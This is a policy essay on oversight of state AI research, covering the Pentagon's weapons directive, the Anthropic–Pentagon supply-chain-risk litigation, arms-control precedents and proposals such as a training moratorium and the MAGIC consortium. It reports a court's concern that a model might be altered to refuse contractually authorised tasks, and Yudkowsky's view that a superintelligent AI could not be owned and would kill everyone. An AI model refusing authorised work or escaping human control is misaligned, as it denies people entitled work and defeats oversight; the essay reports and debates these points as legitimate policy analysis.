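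The weapons directive is easier to track because its earlier versions are public. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described the revision as still pending in late July, and no revised text appears to have become public since. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), applies to every organisation within the department. It covers the design and development of weapons as well as their use, which makes it one of the few American rules that apply to military AI before deployment. It does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which is not part of the department, and a general language model does not count as a weapon system just because a military owns it.

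Software that chooses targets is harder to classify. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that programs that combine sensor data, select targets and decide when to strike are themselves a weapon system, and that the definition should include them. If the Pentagon adopted that view, the directive would apply to much more AI research. A narrower definition would leave such software to the department's other guidance, some of which is not public.

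Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* revealed that the military had revised the Pentagon's targeting doctrine in April 2026 without telling the public. Currently a human starts each action, but the new doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The document is not classified, but the newest version available to the public dates from 2018.

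The Pentagon told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Both accounts can be true, since this statement describes present practice and the chapter is about future systems. Research done now will determine which of those systems are available.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Until 2026 the agencies also faced limits that suppliers had written into their contracts. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude for military operations in 2024. It later sought to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

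NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the two sides disagreed more about who had the authority to rule out these uses than about what the military would do. President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating its military policy.

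Negotiations failed in February 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The designation rested on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

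In the Californian case, the government retreated somewhat when its lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they added that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system. A contractor could therefore build a national-security system with Claude's help but could not make Anthropic a formal subcontractor. This position is hard to reconcile with a fear that the model might be unsafe to rely on.

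In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. She called the government's record "slim" and found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising them. She wrote that they had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

The other case depended on a 2018 law that the Pentagon had used instead of ending its contracts through ordinary procurement channels. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment describes the law as rarely used. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation during the case, and on 25 September it upheld the designation two to one.

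Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned for the majority that, because Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorised by contract. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press (*Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, carried by myMotherLode). The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

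Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a report carried by Formosa Deportiva.

The majority has a good point about reliability, because a commander cannot plan an operation around a tool that may refuse to work. But that is a reason to buy a different tool, which the Pentagon could have done by letting Anthropic's contract end. Anthropic had stated its limits openly. A designation also affects what other companies may use in their work for the department. In its 13 October petition for a rehearing by the full court, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing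 on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

A week later, 17 former national-security officials from administrations of both parties supported the petition. They pointed out that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he issued the formal determination, so the reasons came after the decision. According to MeriTalk, they also warned that companies would hesitate to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. They cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, as evidence of what could be lost by excluding the company. NSPM-11 would let an agency head keep a disfavoured supplier for such work, but it's unclear whether a waiver under the memorandum could override a designation under the 2018 law.

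The government opposed the petition for rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full D.C. Circuit would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

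NSPM-11 has already made the Pentagon's position general policy, whatever the court decides. The memorandum came out while both cases were pending, and its vendor rule applies to every supplier of AI that American forces depend on. An agency that trains its own model does not need the rule, because there is no outside company that could refuse.

### Growing control over private developers

The agencies gained more freedom in 2026, but the government increased its control over the companies. The executive order of 2 June, three days before NSPM-11, included a voluntary pre-release review that relies on a classified benchmark, so a company may have difficulty finding out why its model qualifies. The Commerce Department went further with a compulsory export-control directive that cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

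On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, with a report due in 120 days, and chose the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead it, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

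None of these measures appears to bind the agencies' own research. If the NSA trained a model as capable as Mythos 5 on its own computers, the June order would not lead to an outside examination, because the government, which includes the NSA, does the reviewing. The export-control directive was addressed to Anthropic. The NSA did not sign the accord, so it has promised no external audit.

The Super Intelligence Force could still examine the agencies, and its leader, the director of national intelligence, would know more about their work than almost anyone. But he also heads the intelligence community, so any criticism of its research would be criticism of work he is responsible for.

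### Who reviews the agencies' work?

Officials inside the executive branch can see most closely how the agencies use AI. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting the law and civil liberties, and requires reports on contract waivers to go to the White House. The same officials are under orders to speed up AI adoption. The 2024 framework tried to separate oversight from adoption by requiring civil-liberties officers to write a yearly report and agencies to publish as much of it as secrecy allowed.

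Inspectors general, who are auditors within each department, are more independent because they also report to Congress. Those at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies can examine classified programmes. However, the defence secretary can by law halt an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general into intelligence or sensitive operational plans, among other subjects, if he considers this necessary for national security. Congress must then be notified. An inspector general also needs a standard to audit against. Under the framework, an auditor could have asked for the risk assessment of a high-impact system and reported if it was missing. Neither the framework nor the main text of NSPM-11 requires a comparable document for a large internal training run.

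Congressional committees control the security agencies' funding and can demand secret briefings. The law requires the president to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and the armed services committees oversee the Pentagon's programmes. All these committees have the most power when the executive needs something from them.

One example is the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for unmanned and autonomous systems. The president can establish the command on his own authority and notify Congress within 60 days. But its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth has described may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Without waiting for either, the Pentagon's project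 team had issued internal deadlines for the command by 2 December, as reported by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

A training run on existing government computers needs no new commander and perhaps no new budget line. The committees could still ask about it, but only if they knew enough to do so. Members would also need staff with the security clearance and technical skill to judge whether a model was dangerous.

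Courts can review only what a party to a lawsuit can bring before them. Anthropic could sue because it had lost business, and Judge Lin could then examine the government's written reasons. Secret research rarely leaves anyone able to show a similar loss. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared surveillance could not sue, because they could not show that the government was about to intercept their calls. Someone worried about a secret model would have at least as much trouble showing an injury.

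An agency employee who thinks an experiment is reckless can report it to an inspector general or, through set procedures, to an intelligence committee. The 2024 framework told agencies to update their whistleblower protections so that staff could report AI that improperly harmed safety, privacy or civil liberties. The main text of NSPM-11 does not include this instruction, so the employee would have to rely on older laws, which Congress wrote without AI in mind.

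## What did nuclear, chemical and biological agreements do about state programmes?

The inspectors general, committees and courts that can review an American agency's AI research all belong to the agency's own government. Weapons agreements deal with a harder case, in which one state wants to know what another state's laboratories are doing. Since 1946 governments have proposed or adopted at least four approaches: an international body that owns the dangerous work, an exemption for only some states, a ban on hostile purposes with no verification, and a ban with inspectors who may enter military sites.

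### The 1946 plan for international ownership

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the State Department asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. The consultants first tried to design a system of inspection, but then unanimously rejected inspection as the main safeguard, according to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

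The consultants started from the overlap between peaceful and military work. A reactor that produces heat for a power station can also produce plutonium for a bomb, so if states may run such reactors on a promise not to build weapons, an inspector has to work out what the operator intends. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists worked. Few able scientists would want that job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and could not look for a factory built on a principle they had never heard of. A state that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme.

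The consultants therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from states. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits and run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. Only the Authority would be allowed to research atomic explosives. States and companies could still do other research, produce medical isotopes and, under licence, run reactors on fuel treated to make it unsuitable for bombs.

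The consultants wanted the Authority, which was meant to prevent atomic war, to study atomic weapons itself. They thought that a ban on such research would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone ignorant of what was possible, and that the Authority had to know more than anyone who tried to evade it. In the terms used for AI today, they wanted a single international project for one entire class of state security research.

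Ownership by the Authority would have made violations easier to recognise. Any uranium mine it did not run would have been a violation, whatever the owner said the ore was for, whereas finding a mine would not prove a violation if states could mine for peaceful purposes. In case the Authority collapsed, the consultants also proposed spreading its plants among countries, so that no state could gain a decisive lead by seizing the ones on its own soil.

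The plan depended on two claims about physics. The first was that nobody could make atomic explosives without uranium. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly more difficult if clay or iron would do instead. The second was that treated fuel gave a long warning, because a state that seized the fuel of a licensed power reactor might need two or three years to turn it into a few bombs. The second claim was wrong, so the plan's safety margin was smaller than it seemed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who studied the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that such treatment is not technically possible, though people believed in it at the time.

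The United States would have handed over its programme in stages, beginning with raw materials and ending with explosives. The plan did not require it to stop making bombs at the outset. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged that any plan of international control would probably speed up the end of the American monopoly. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson's committee, which supervised the report's consultants, estimated that disclosing the facts needed just to discuss the plan at the United Nations might save a capable rival up to one year out of five.

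### How the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had by then changed the plan so that violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and the permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto in atomic matters. Private industry would take over much of the mining. A survey of Soviet uranium would come early, but the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

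Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first. Every state would destroy its atomic weapons within three months of the treaty's entry into force, each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had atomic weapons, so only it would have had to disarm. In December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto because international control was pointless without Soviet participation.

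Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, although it probably mattered little. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, observed that if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, even by declaring war, whatever the Security Council did.

The order of steps was a more serious obstacle. Wallace compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits. The United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have quit partway through, having learned where Soviet resources were and still holding its own bombs.

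The Soviet government had other reasons to refuse, since inspectors might find targets for a preventive attack and openness might weaken the regime. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected the United States to control any international authority in practice. Yet the American military had good reason to want information, because the first Soviet test in 1949 surprised most of its planners. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without seeming to Moscow like an existential threat.

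A fairer offer would probably have failed too. After August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials thought that the bomb gave them diplomatic leverage and that their monopoly would last for years. By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Because no international authority was created, the episode does not show whether one would have run the work well. It is better evidence about the transition to international control, since the leading state and its rival could not agree on who should give something up first.

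*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that writers on AI mostly treat the plan as a warning. One study it reviews concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Another, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, nevertheless revives the idea of international control.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its five weapon states

By 1964 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets these five keep their weapons, while every other party promises never to acquire any. The exemption applies to particular states, and no others can join them because the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

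Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states may not help other states acquire nuclear weapons and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks, to all peaceful nuclear material in the other parties to the treaty. The treaty does not require the five to accept safeguards, and their weapons laboratories remain closed to the agency.

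The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a good record with the states it binds. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. Five of them are exempt under the treaty, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is not the only reason the number stayed low, because many states could rely on an American or Soviet alliance instead of building their own bombs. The exempt states' stockpiles grew until the mid-1980s, when the world had roughly 70,000 warheads, and the reductions since then came more from separate agreements between Washington and Moscow than from the treaty.

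The treaty also failed to stop some of its parties from cheating. Iraq worked secretly on enrichment in the 1980s, in part at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors were there to account for the material Iraq had declared, not to search the other buildings. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, IAEA members agreed on an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that accept it.

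### The submarine exemption

States without nuclear weapons have a smaller exemption, based on purpose. The treaty requires safeguards only on peaceful nuclear activities, so it does not require them on a submarine reactor, which is military but not a weapon. According to *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025), by former IAEA official Tariq Rauf, Italy and Germany raised this point during the treaty negotiations and later helped to put the exemption into paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the model for the IAEA's safeguards agreements.

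Under paragraph 14, a state that wants to fuel a submarine informs the IAEA and promises not to use the material in weapons. The two then agree to suspend normal safeguards while the material is in military use. The state has to keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of this material, and safeguards resume when it returns to peaceful use. The agency's agreement covers matters such as timing and reporting, and does not involve approving the military activity or learning its secrets.

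Submarine fuel can be weapon-grade uranium, so a state might withdraw some from safeguards for a submarine and put it into bombs instead. According to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine program poses no proliferation concerns*, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, described the technical problem as making sure that all the uranium that left harbour is still there when the submarine returns. Existing nuclear navies offer little help with this. According to Rauf's *Driving Nuclear Submarines Through IAEA Safeguards*, those that use highly enriched fuel will not let inspectors near their fleets.

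AUKUS, the 2021 pact under which Britain and the United States are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines, is the current test case. The partners plan to supply complete, welded reactor units, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. To make a bomb, Australia would have to cut open a reactor and then process the fuel in a plant it does not have. It is therefore unlikely to cheat, but a lenient arrangement for Australia could become a precedent for less trusted states.

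By late November 2026 no country had concluded a paragraph 14 arrangement, and Australia and Brazil were still in talks, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. The three AUKUS partners defended their position at the IAEA's board in September (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026). They argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's drafters foresaw naval propulsion, and that states may transfer nuclear material at any level of enrichment if it is not for weapons and they meet their safeguards obligations. They also said Australia's arrangement would go to the board "for appropriate action", which leaves open whether the board could reject it. British and American submarines will begin rotating through Australia in 2027, but they need no arrangement because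 they belong to nuclear-weapon states.

In a second case, South Korea notified the IAEA that it wanted to begin talks on submarine safeguards, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026), and technical consultations started on 8 October. South Korea plans to make its own fuel from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent, whereas weapons typically use more than 90 per cent. On 18 November China's ambassador objected that the IAEA's board and all member states should decide how the agency monitors the fuel. The US State Department replied that the IAEA already has the authority to negotiate, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. Washington prefers confidential talks between the applicant and a technical agency, which protect military secrets. China's proposal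 would give the applicant's neighbours a say, but it would also let rivals delay the exemption for political reasons.

Iran's government says it needs its enriched uranium, including material enriched to 60 per cent, for nuclear-powered ships and submarines, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026). The IAEA estimated the stock of 60 per cent material at about 440 kilograms before Israel and the United States attacked Iranian sites in June 2025, and inspectors have not been able to verify it since. Iran has no nuclear submarine and no paragraph 14 arrangement, so the provision does not excuse it from safeguards. But once a treaty allows a military purpose, any state can cite that purpose to explain material it would otherwise have no good reason to hold.

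### Biological weapons and the protective exemption

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 gives no state special status. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins except in types and quantities justified for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". An army may therefore keep some anthrax to test its detectors and vaccines, but the treaty does not specify how much. It also does not mention research, so a state may study a dangerous organism as long as it does not begin to develop a weapon, though it is often unclear where research ends and development begins.

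The convention has no inspectorate. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975. By then it was setting up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products but secretly developed plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases as weapons. At its height Biopreparat employed perhaps 30,000 people at dozens of sites. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said that its factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax a year in wartime. No country could justify that quantity for testing vaccines, but outsiders had no right to inspect the factory.

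In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Biopreparat remained largely hidden until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. By then the programme, which involved tens of thousands of people, had run for about fifteen years under a treaty that banned it. Pasechnik's defection did more to expose it than the treaty's procedures did.

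Suspicion helped keep the programme going. Alibek said he had believed that the United States had a similar secret programme until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. The consultants of 1946 had predicted this fear, and the convention provided for no inspections that might have relieved it. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to exchange visits, but Russia never opened its military biological laboratories and the process gradually ended.

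The protective exemption causes disputes even when a government may be acting in good faith. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment, and planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. Officials called all this defensive, on the grounds that defenders need to know what they may face. That argument is reasonable for the anthrax research but weaker for the bomblet, because the convention bans devices designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes, with no exception for protective work.

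Two months earlier, the United States had rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the convention. It argued that the measures would not catch cheats but would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. The parties still exchange yearly declarations, which cover biodefence programmes, but many submit none, and nobody checks the declarations on site.

### Chemical weapons and inspections of military sites

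The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also has a test of purpose, but it adds quantity limits and inspections. It permits toxic chemicals for peaceful uses, for protection against chemical weapons, for military uses that do not depend on poisoning people, and for law enforcement. For the most dangerous agents, such as sarin, a state may hold no more than one tonne in total for research, medical and protective purposes. Apart from minor quantities made elsewhere, it must produce them at one small declared facility, which is open to inspection and whose main reaction vessels together hold at most 500 litres. These rules let a defence laboratory test gas masks against real sarin, but they prevent the state from building up an arsenal under the label of protective research.

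States that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention had to declare their chemical weapons and production plants, including military ones, within 30 days. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), then verified the destruction. Eight states declared a total of about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last remaining declared stockpile in July 2023, sixteen years after the treaty's original deadline.

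The treaty provides challenge inspections for undeclared sites. Any party can request one anywhere in another party's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop a request it considers abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The inspected state must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country, and let them in within 108 hours.

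The host can then protect unrelated secrets through managed access. It may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals, and ask inspectors to enter only some of the buildings, which they choose at random. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. For example, if inspectors suspect that a hangar with a secret radar also holds nerve agent, the host can put a sheet over the radar, and the inspectors can still take samples from the floor.

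No party is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and could expect a request in return. A 1998 US statute also weakened the procedure by letting the president refuse an inspection in the United States that may threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such exception. The treaty therefore has a detailed procedure for entering a secret military site, but there is no record of how it would work against a government determined to hide something.

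Some governments hid parts of their chemical weapons programmes. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Its declaration was incomplete, and OPCW investigators later attributed several sarin and chlorine attacks to its air force. In 2018, a year after Russia finished destroying its declared weapons, someone used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies involvement. An assassination requires only grams of nerve agent, an amount inspectors are unlikely to find.

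The Chemical Weapons Convention's exemption for permitted purposes, which include law enforcement, also caused trouble. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in a gas based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid, which killed more than 120 hostages. Russia could call this law enforcement. The treaty's members did not decide until 2021, by a vote, that law enforcement does not cover the use of such drugs as aerosols.

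Even so, the Chemical Weapons Convention restrained state programmes better than the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because inspectors checked that states gave up their weapons and partly because many of those states no longer much wanted them. By 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons, which were ageing, dangerous to store and of doubtful military value. The treaty has worked less well with governments like Syria's, which still found such weapons useful.

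### Which lessons apply to AI?

Any comparison with AI depends on what an inspector can see, how much civilian and military work overlap, and how soon a state benefits from cheating. The times in the table are rough.

| | What inspectors can look for | Overlap of civilian and military work | Time before a violation pays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear** | Uranium, large plants, radioactive traces | High for reactor fuel, low for the bomb itself | One to three months from highly enriched uranium in used fuel to bomb parts, by IAEA planning figures; years for a new programme |
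| **Biological** | Very little, since a small culture can restart production | Very high | Weeks to grow an agent, longer for a reliable weapon |
| **Chemical** | Bulk agent, ingredients, residues | High for ingredients, low for nerve agents | Weeks or months for a useful stockpile |
| **AI** | Chips and electricity during training, then only a file | Very high | Weeks or months for a large training run, after which the model is usable almost at once |

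During training, AI resembles the nuclear case because a large run needs thousands of specialised chips, so the consultants' argument about uranium mines applies quite well. Breaching a compute ceiling that applies to everyone, like the one in Scher and colleagues' treaty, gives a clearer warning than breaching a rule based on the purpose of the training. How inspectors would find and monitor the chips is a separate technical question.

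After training, AI is closer to biology. A finished model is a set of numbers that fits on a few disks, so an inspector who arrives late may find nothing to count or seal. The model may also spread. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the philosopher Toby Ord infers from the leaks out of the wartime bomb programmes that key AI ideas would escape even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. If he is right, exempting one state's laboratory could also help its rivals.

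International ownership would be harder to introduce for AI than it would have been for uranium in 1946, when there was hardly any civilian nuclear industry to take over and governments controlled the research. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies do most AI development, that AI already matters to the economy, and that controlling the nuclear supply chain appears to disrupt industry less than controlling AI's would. An AI authority with the powers proposed in 1946 would have to take machines away from companies that are using them.

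The biological convention is a poor model for an AI agreement because it separates banned from permitted work by purpose, even though almost all the work is dual-use. If states banned offensive cyber models but allowed defensive ones, every agency would describe its research as defensive. The chemical convention is a more promising model. Negotiators could follow it by allowing each state a fixed amount of computing for protective research at a declared site. A tonne of sarin is as deadly now as it was in 1997, but an AI quota would have to shrink as better algorithms made the same amount of computing more powerful.

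Managed access would work better for some AI rules than for others. Inspectors checking a limit on training compute could examine the chips and their records while the host kept the model hidden. To check a limit on capability, they would have to test the model. If it belonged to an intelligence agency, its answers might reveal classified training data, which managed access is supposed to protect.

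The consultants of 1946 wanted a violation to be visible early enough for other states to respond, and thought a power reactor would give them two or three years. A large training run would give a few months at most. The reward for cheating might also be greater with AI. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can be sure of retaliating after an attack, but see no similar plateau for AI. A state that discovered a rival's secret bomb programme late could still deter it with its own arsenal, but if a lead in AI helps its owner to extend that lead, a state that discovered a secret AI programme late might never catch up. Nobody knows whether AI leads grow in this way, but a government that believes they do will be reluctant to accept an exemption for its rivals or to give up its own.

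Negotiators would also face the 1946 dispute about the order of steps. A register of all advanced chips is a natural first step, because no one can verify a limit without knowing where the chips are. But a country that is behind would have to show its rival where its military computing centres are before the rival had given up any training runs.

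## What would central control of all advanced AI look like?

The main plans for central control disagree about whether anyone should keep building more powerful AI. Two would stop every developer, while two would let one international organisation continue and keep everyone else below a limit. The limits in all four plans apply to governments as well as companies, but only one plan explains in any detail how outsiders would ensure that a defence ministry complied.

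### A moratorium without exceptions

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. His article in TIME magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), calls for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. "There can be no exceptions, including for governments or militaries," he writes.

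One of Yudkowsky's reasons is his belief that an AI much more intelligent than humans "can have no true owner" and would kill everyone, including the citizens of the country that built it. An army that trained one would not gain a weapon. His other reason is that if the United States begins the moratorium, China has to see that Washington is trying to prevent a disaster and is not seeking an advantage. An exempt Pentagon laboratory would suggest the opposite.

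The argument about China is more robust than the claim about ownership. Someone who believes that an army could control a very powerful AI will reject the ownership claim and may want an exemption for their own side. But they still have to explain why China would stop its research while the US military continued.

Yudkowsky considers only one exception, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train it on internet text, and would have to stop training before it began to talk or plan. He would drop even this exception if it complicated matters at all. A defence ministry could make a similar case for exempting a model that only recognises submarines in sonar recordings, but Yudkowsky's preference for a simple rule would count against that exemption too.

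To enforce the moratorium, he would shut down the large clusters of chips used for training, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system, lowering the cap as algorithms improve. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he would have other states destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of war. Armed forces would have to end their own advanced AI research and help stop others from doing it. The article does not give a figure for the cap or describe an inspection body.

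The willingness to go to war drew the most serious criticism. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* warned of extreme geopolitical risks from what he called "GPU imperialism". Another thought the dispute depended on the probability of catastrophe. He wrote that almost everyone would call the proposal deranged if the probability were about 1 per cent, but almost everyone would support it if the probability were 50 per cent or more.

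Yudkowsky answers that building such a system with present methods would most likely cause extinction, so a limited war would be the smaller danger. That argument persuades only people who share his estimate. Scher and colleagues at MIRI later offered one that requires less certainty. They think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies a halt, because regulators already impose strict rules on nuclear plants to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The comparison supports strict rules for AI, but nuclear regulators can enforce their rules without risking a war.

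### One laboratory for the world

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, much as the authority proposed in 1946 would have been the only body allowed to study atomic explosives. Member states would ban everyone else from training models with more than a set amount of computing power (the paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP).

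In 2023, outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times that limit. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest runs had reached about 10²⁶, a hundred times the limit. If MAGIC's rule took effect now, every leading developer would have to stop training new models of the kind it sells today. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue.

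MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make versions whose behaviour they could predict and limit. They would build a more capable model only after showing the existing version was safe. The first products would be scientific results, such as medical discoveries, which the consortium could share with all member states at little cost. General-purpose systems would come later, if at all.

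The site would resemble an intelligence agency. Staff would need background checks and would work in separate compartments on computers not connected to the internet. They could go to prison for revealing secrets, and would not be allowed to work on similar projects after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Even researchers from member states would see results only after vetting, since a technique that makes a small model safer might also make a large one more powerful.

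Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would do much of the enforcement. Member states would require them to block any training run above the limit. The proposal assumes this would need no new domestic monitoring because the companies already track how much computing their customers use. For the longer term, members would keep a directory of advanced chips. They would also restrict exports of chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that had not signed or did not comply.

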